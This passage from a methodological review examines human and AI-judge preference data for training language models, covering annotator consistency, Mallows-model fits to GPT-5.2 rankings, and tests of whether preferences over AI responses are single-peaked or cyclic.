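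A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Most annotators were below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

The ratio did have a strong negative correlation with an annotator's average harm rating (−0.65). The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, so inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common value.

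The ratio alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because two annotators who never make a mistake can have very different ratios. Suppose there are ten prompts, numbered from least to most harmful, and the last five belong to one theme. A strict annotator gives 100 to prompts 5 to 10 and 0 to the rest. Their ratings within the theme are all 100, so their ratio is 0. A permissive annotator gives 100 only to prompts 9 and 10. Their ratings vary more within the theme than across random sets of prompts, and their ratio is about 1.7. Both annotators apply a fixed standard and would give the same ratings if asked again. The strict annotator's average rating is 60 and the permissive annotator's is 20, so the example reproduces the negative correlation without any noise. Some of the correlation in the real data may arise in the same way.

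The paper's abstract also overstates the effect of filtering. It says that filtering shifts the mean rating by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves' means. Removing one half shifts the whole pool's mean by only half that, about 6.6 points.

To count the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and classified each prompt by majority, with a threshold of 50. Drawing from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing from only the less consistent half changed 11. The total is 28 flips, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. If so, only 17 of those flips come from filtering out the inconsistent annotators.

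Even 17 flips are hard to interpret without a baseline, because dropping a random half of the annotators would also flip some prompts, especially in a dataset with so many borderline cases. A flip at a threshold of 50 also need not involve any change in ranking. If a group of annotators rates everything ten points lower, prompts will cross the threshold although their order stays the same. The result should concern developers who turn ratings into yes-or-no labels, but it is weak evidence about the median ranking.

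The paper's practical proposal is more useful for testing noise models. It recommends that 5–8% of each annotator's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. If annotators don't remember their first answer, the agreement formula also applies to one person's two answers, and real disagreement between people no longer affects the result.

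In the earlier example, where people split 84 to 16 and erred 10% of the time, annotators would agree with themselves 82% of the time and with one another 65% of the time. The self-agreement rate gives the correct error rate, and the gap between the two rates shows the real disagreement. Twenty repeats per annotator, about the minimum that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would give only a rough estimate for each person. Self-agreement rates within one standard error of 82% correspond to values of φ from 0.05 to 0.19. Pooling the repeats from a hundred annotators would give a good estimate.

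### A Mallows model fitted to an AI judge

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did fit a Mallows model to rankings of AI responses, but an AI judge produced the rankings. They wanted to know whether a language model reflects the public's values better if its annotators resemble the public. They trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B on preference data from PRISM. The first used data from all the annotators, and the second used a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the United States. The third used data from a panel of 145 people, drawn by a lottery with demographic quotas (sortition). The fourth used everyone's data but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn.

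These four models and the untrained model answered 3,000 questions based on principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had written. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time, which produced 15,000 rankings. The median ranking put the sortition panel's model first, then the representative subset's model, the weighted version, the version trained on everyone and the untrained model. The fitted Mallows model had the same ranking as its centre, and so did all 1,000 refits to random resamples of the data.

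Sana and colleagues report a φ of 0.219, apparently on a different scale from the one used here. If 0.219 were a dispersion, each model would beat the one ranked just below it 82% of the time, far more often than it did. If it is instead an exponent, so that each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−0.219), the dispersion is about 0.80 and each model should beat the one just below it 55% of the time.

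On that reading, the Mallows model gets the overall spread roughly right but the spacing wrong. The sortition panel's model beat the next one 57.6% of the time, while the weighted version beat the version trained on everyone 52.0% of the time. The Mallows model requires these two rates to be equal, but their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The average Borda scores, which run from 0 for last place to 4 for first, show the same problem.

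| Model's training data | Observed Borda score | Mallows prediction, φ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sortition panel | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| Representative subset | 2.12 | 2.22 |
| Everyone, weighted | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| None | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The Mallows model predicts a gap of about 0.21 between each model and the next, but the observed gaps range from 0.08 to 0.44. Plackett–Luce allows uneven gaps, so it might well fit better, but the paper gives a held-out likelihood only for the Mallows model.

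The judge was also fairly consistent, despite the dispersion of 0.80. The average Kendall correlation between its repeated rankings of the same five answers was 0.776, which means that two runs agreed on 89% of pairs on average. If each question has its own true ranking, a Mallows model with a φ of only about 0.15 would produce that correlation. The pooled data give a much higher φ mainly because different models gave the best answer to different questions, and fitting one centre to all the questions treats this real variation as noise.

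The Mallows model may describe this judge fairly well within a single question. With φ at 0.15, the chance-corrected agreement on the best answer (Fleiss' kappa) should be about 0.68 if each of the ranked models comes first about equally often. The observed value was 0.71. This is only one number, but the predicted value could have been much further off.

These results are weak evidence about human annotators. The judge ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, so the runs differed mainly in the order of the answers. The five runs on each question were so similar that, by the earlier formula for correlated votes, the 15,000 rankings are equivalent to only about 3,700 independent ones. Any bias of GPT-5.2 would affect all the rankings without making the consensus less stable. For example, it may be biased toward length, since the longer of two answers won 53.7% of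 comparisons. Longer answers may have been better, but 53.7% is higher than the 52.0% win rate that separates two of the models.

A direct test would need people's complete rankings of the same AI responses. The Habermas Machine dataset contains such rankings from groups of five. A researcher could estimate a group's central ranking from four members, use it to predict the fifth member's ranking, and compare the Mallows model's predictions with those of Plackett–Luce and a mixture model fitted over many groups. Where tastes differ, a single central ranking may predict very little, as it did for the sushi rankings described earlier.

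## Are preferences over AI responses single-peaked?

If annotators' preferences are single-peaked, the median annotator's favourite response beats every other response by a majority, and if it is chosen, nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite. No published study seems to have tested this condition on people's rankings of AI responses. The nearest evidence, from elections, policy debates and studies of why people prefer one response to another, makes exact single-peakedness look very unlikely. Approximate single-peakedness is more plausible, mainly where the responses differ in one obvious way.

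### Which datasets could fail the test?

Rankings of only two responses are always single-peaked, so a test for single-peakedness needs at least three responses to the same prompt. It also needs several annotators who ranked the same responses, because one person's ranking is always single-peaked on the axis that lists the responses in the order that person ranked them.

Most preference data lack either comparisons of more than two responses or several people's judgments of the same responses. HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues, consists of pairs. So do MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset of 12,000 pairs that *Diverging Preferences* analyses. In PRISM, no two people scored the same responses.

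Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, come closer. Their dataset, Community Alignment, includes 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten people judged. They also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, so about 5,000 people judged the same four responses to each prompt. But they asked people only for their favourite response.

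| Data | Responses per prompt | People per item | What each person reports | Can it fail the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3–5 | Scores or a preference | No |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | A preference | No |
| PRISM | Several | 1 | Scores | No |
| Community Alignment survey | 4 | About 5,000 | A favourite | No |
| Habermas Machine | 4 | 5 | A full ranking | Yes |

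A list of annotators' favourite responses fits every axis, because any response can be someone's peak. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) calls such a profile "possibly single-peaked", meaning that one could complete the rankings so that they all fit one axis.

Swapping an annotator's top two responses never affects whether the ranking fits an axis. With three responses, the fit depends only on which one each annotator ranks last, and with four, it depends only on which two they rank at the bottom and in what order. Preference datasets usually record the top of the ranking, but checking for single-peaked preferences requires the bottom.

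That leaves the Habermas Machine's group rankings of AI-written statements. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings of the same five answers, from the study of sortition panels, also meet both requirements, but they would show how one AI judge varies between runs, not how people's preferences differ.

### Finding the axis

Suppose five annotators rank four responses as follows.

| Annotator | Ranking, best first |
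|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | c, b, d, a |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 5 | b, c, d, a |

Only a response at an end of the axis can be ranked last. Here a and d are ranked last, so the axis must be a, b, c, d or a, c, b, d. Annotator 2 ranks c below both a and b, so c cannot lie between them, which rules out the second order. All five rankings fit the first, so the profile is single-peaked. The peaks are b, b, b, c and c, so the median peak is b.

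The same outside-in method works for longer lists, and Elkind and colleagues give a version that runs in time proportional to the size of the data. With four responses, a developer can try all 12 axes.

Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that when no axis makes every ranking single-peaked, the rankings contain at least one of two patterns. In the first, three responses each come last among the three in some annotator's ranking. In the second, two annotators rank three responses in opposite orders, but both prefer a fourth response to the middle one.

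Suppose one annotator ranks four responses d, a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them d, c, b, a. No axis makes both rankings single-peaked. A response ranked last must be at an end of the axis, so the ends are a and c. If the order is a, b, d, c, the first annotator ranks b below both its neighbors, and if it is a, d, b, c, the second annotator does. This could easily happen with AI responses. If a, b and c are short, medium and long versions of an answer and d is better written, both annotators have single-peaked preferences over length, but no axis fits all four responses because both rank d first.

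A single annotator can also stop a large profile from being single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives the example of a large electorate in which everyone votes either a > b > c > d or d > c > b > a. One additional vote of a > b > d > c, which differs from the first ranking by one swap, puts a third response in last place, so no axis fits all the votes.

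### Measuring how close a profile comes

A pass-or-fail test is therefore of little use with many annotators. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses a graded measure, S, the largest share of people whose rankings all fit one axis. If the best axis fits the rankings of eight out of ten annotators, S is 0.8, and removing the other two annotators would make the remaining rankings single-peaked.

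If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that one fits a given axis is

$$S_{\min} = \frac{2^{m-1}}{m!},$$

which is 67% for three responses, 33% for four and 13% for five. S cannot fall below this value unless there are ties. Each ranking fits that share of all possible axes, so an average axis fits that share of the rankings, and the best axis fits at least as many. To compare lists of different lengths, List and colleagues rescale S as (S − S_min)/(1 − S_min), which is 0 at the minimum and 1 for a single-peaked profile.

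In small groups, searching for the best axis can produce a high S by chance. If five annotators rank four responses at random, some axis fits all five rankings 4.7% of the time and at least four of them 43% of the time. An S of 0.8 in a single group of this size is therefore very weak evidence that preferences are single-peaked.

Agreement among annotators also raises S. Identical rankings always share an axis, and *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) shows that single-peaked profiles, though very unlikely when voters rank at random, can become much more likely when voters are similar. Suppose a large crowd ranks four responses with Mallows noise at φ = 0.5 around the true ranking a, b, c, d. The best-fitting axis is then d, b, a, c, with the two worst responses at the ends. It fits 65% of the annotators, nearly twice the minimum, even though none of them had such an axis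 in mind.

### Elections and public debates

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, tested thousands of profiles, each with 30 votes on 15 candidates, from 12 datasets. Only 1.3% were single-peaked. Nearly all of these came from weekly rankings of fighters, where each week counts as a voter and the order barely changes. Making a typical profile single-peaked would require removing about 23 of its 30 votes.

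This is weak evidence about annotators, because most of the "voters" are races, weeks or economic indicators, not people. Single-peakedness is also hard to satisfy with 15 candidates, since a random ranking of 15 has about a 1 in 80 million chance of fitting a given axis.

Boehmer and Schaar also cite results for real voters. In two sets of votes from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and over 10,000 voters, the best axis fitted less than 5% of the votes, though that may still be far above the 0.07% expected by chance. Two axes together fitted many more voters. A study of three- and four-candidate profiles built from Netflix ratings found that 0.03% were single-peaked, and another study, of five-candidate elections at the American Psychological Association, found no evidence of single-peakedness.

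The most relevant data come from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. List and colleagues compared people's rankings of the same options before and after nine such polls, which covered 13 issues. The table shows five of them.

| Issue | Options | People | S before | S after | Minimum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing local tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 132 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
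| Electricity policies, one Texas utility | 4 | 232 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Electricity goals, same utility | 5 | 232 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 132 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 258 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

(The monarchy figures can lie below the minimum because some people ranked options as equal.)

On average, S rose by 0.10. The gains came on the ten issues that had received less public attention, with almost no overall change on the three that people already knew well. S rose by an average of 0.15 among participants who ended the weekend knowing more, and by 0.05 among the rest. The largest gain was on tax sharing, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

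List and colleagues argue that deliberation leads people to agree on what their disagreement is about. In a debate about energy, for example, participants may come to see coal, gas and wind as steps from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. They can then rank the options consistently with that order, even if they want different things. In support, List and colleagues report that agreement about the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues, so growing consensus does not seem to explain the rise in S.

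That check is incomplete because it uses only first choices, and S depends on the lower places. If deliberation convinced most people that one option was the worst, S could rise even as their first choices diverged. Still, the average rise is hard to attribute to chance, and in an experiment within the New Haven poll, most of the change on tax sharing occurred during the discussion of that topic.

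Annotators usually work alone and see each set of responses for the first time, so the pre-deliberation figures are probably the better guide. For the eight less prominent issues with four options, these ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, all below the 0.65 that Mallows noise alone would produce at φ = 0.5. An annotation guideline that names the quality in dispute might help people see a common axis, as the discussions did, but that is a guess.

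### Have people's preferences over AI responses formed cycles?

A majority cycle would show that a profile is not single-peaked, but the absence of a cycle is only weak evidence that it is. When five people rank four responses at random, there is a Condorcet winner 86% of the time, but the rankings are single-peaked on a shared axis only 4.7% of the time. If two of three annotators report d, a, b, c and the third reports d, c, b, a, the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, but the profile contains the second forbidden pattern and so is not single-peaked. In the Deliberative Polls, every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussion, even when the best axis fitted only 24% of the participants.

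Research on AI training often assumes that cycles are common. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that with at least three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes a random model in which every ranking is possible and the weights stay within fixed bounds. It does not apply to single-peaked preferences, which rule out most rankings. Data are needed to determine whether people's preferences resemble the random model.

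*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds its dataset of cycles from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses on several criteria. In its example, response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The honesty ranking is therefore C, A, B, and the cycle appears only because B and C are compared on helpfulness instead. If one annotator cared only about honesty and another only about helpfulness, they would disagree about B and C, so there would be no majority cycle.

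Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a component for cycles to an ordinary reward model. With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, this raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. This small gain on a general benchmark is only indirect evidence that people's preferences contain cycles, because the component might help even without them by giving the model more flexibility.

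The clearest evidence of inconsistency concerns language models' own choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. They presented each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with several wordings. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

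Chawla and colleagues tested for a violation weaker than a cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices came from a single set of scores with the same kind of noise on every item, it would choose A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 80% would break this rule without creating a cycle. They found more violations than chance could explain for almost every model and task. But the choices were repeated choices by language models, and the items were not AI responses.

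### How many dimensions do preferences have?

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of several rankings to each model's choices. They also fitted a mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas and estimated an effective number of 2.57 rankings. Several rankings can still fit a single dimension. If half the population ranks four responses a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them in reverse, both rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. The effective number is also hard to interpret as a count of values, because it reached 4.86 for one model's comparisons of city populations, which have right answers.

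In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two anonymous models. They asked it what might explain each choice, then grouped similar explanations and dropped rare ones, which left 21 categories. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

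These categories cover 89% of the 4,469 distinct phrases that GPT-4o produced, though the abstract describes this as over 89% of the variation between individuals. As a check, 50 people tried to explain other users' choices, and they picked "other reasons" only 8% of the time. The list is therefore a reasonable description of what people care about, but these results don't show how people differ from one another.

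It also doesn't show that there are 21 dimensions. The researchers asked GPT-4o to describe each preference as wanting more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness became separate categories even though they may be opposite directions on one scale of length. Clarity and accuracy are different because nearly everybody wants more of both. If responses differed only in accuracy, all annotators would have the same peak and would disagree only by mistake, so a noise model would be appropriate.

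*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a similar emphasis on substance. An AI classifier found qualities related to helpfulness in 90.1% of annotators' written reasons and style in 5.9%. The second figure may understate the role of style, because the researchers had told annotators to focus on substance and people do not always notice or admit what influences them.

Together, these studies suggest that people usually weigh several qualities at once. If so, a single axis is unlikely to capture preferences over responses that vary freely, because some responses will be better written or more accurate regardless of where they fall on that axis.

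### Which axes might work?

Length is the easiest candidate axis to test, because a developer can measure it before anyone ranks the responses. A person also plausibly has an ideal length and likes answers less as they get shorter or longer than that. But the ideal depends on the question, and longer answers usually contain more information and more chances for error. Length would probably fit best as an axis if the responses were shorter and longer versions of the same answer.

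Suppose three responses are ordered by caution, from a refusal to a partial answer with warnings to a full answer. Rankings are single-peaked on this axis unless they put the partial answer last. An annotator might do this because they think a vague answer about a dangerous topic neither helps the user nor avoids the risk. Whether caution works as an axis therefore depends on how many annotators like the partial answer least, which a developer could find out by asking them for their least favourite response.

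Political and cultural slant seems more promising, and Zhang and colleagues have already built suitable responses. Three of the four responses to each prompt in their survey were written and selected to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position between them. Most prompts used one of two scales from research on global values: secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. The fourth response was an ordinary Llama 3.3 answer with no planned place on the scale.

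Zhang and colleagues scored one end of each scale as 1, the other as 0 and the balanced response as 0.5, then averaged each person's choices. Most averages clustered around the middle, with many people on either side. This does not show that preferences are single-peaked, because someone who always chose the balanced response and someone who chose opposite ends equally often would both average 0.5. People's second choices are also unknown. One more question would test the axis by asking people who chose one end whether they prefer the balanced response or the other end. If their preferences are single-peaked along that axis, they should prefer the balanced response, whereas half of them would by chance.

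The survey also shows why a developer cannot simply rank whatever a model produces. When the researchers sampled four responses at random from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Annotators who disagree about such sets are probably disagreeing about something other than these values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

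### A direct test

Researchers could run a first test on the Habermas Machine data without new annotation. For each group, they could find the axis that fits as many of four members' rankings as possible, then check whether the fifth member's ranking fits it too. If people ranked at random, the fifth ranking would fit a third of the time, however thorough the search for the axis. Agreement between members would raise that rate even without a shared axis, so researchers should also simulate groups with the same level of agreement from Mallows and Plackett–Luce models. A success rate clearly above both the random and simulated rates would be evidence for single-peakedness.

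Choosing the axis in advance would make the test stronger. A researcher could take 50 prompts and write four responses to each that differ, as nearly as possible, only in length, caution or slant. Ten annotators would rank each set in full, giving 500 rankings. If the axis fitted 65% of them, the standard error would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more because the same annotators would rank several sets. Fixing the axis removes the advantage of searching for one, but the comparison with simulated consensus is still necessary. Asking annotators to rank some sets twice would show how many of the rankings that don't fit come from annotators who contradict themselves.

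Annotators who prefer an answer at either end of the axis would be the most informative. If preferences are single-peaked by length, those who like the shortest answer best should rank the longest last, and those who like the longest best should rank the shortest last. Any annotator's ranking that puts a middle answer last would count against the axis.

A developer who only wants to use the median-peak rule could run a narrower test on the same data by counting how often the median peak beats every other response by a majority, whether or not every ranking fits the axis.
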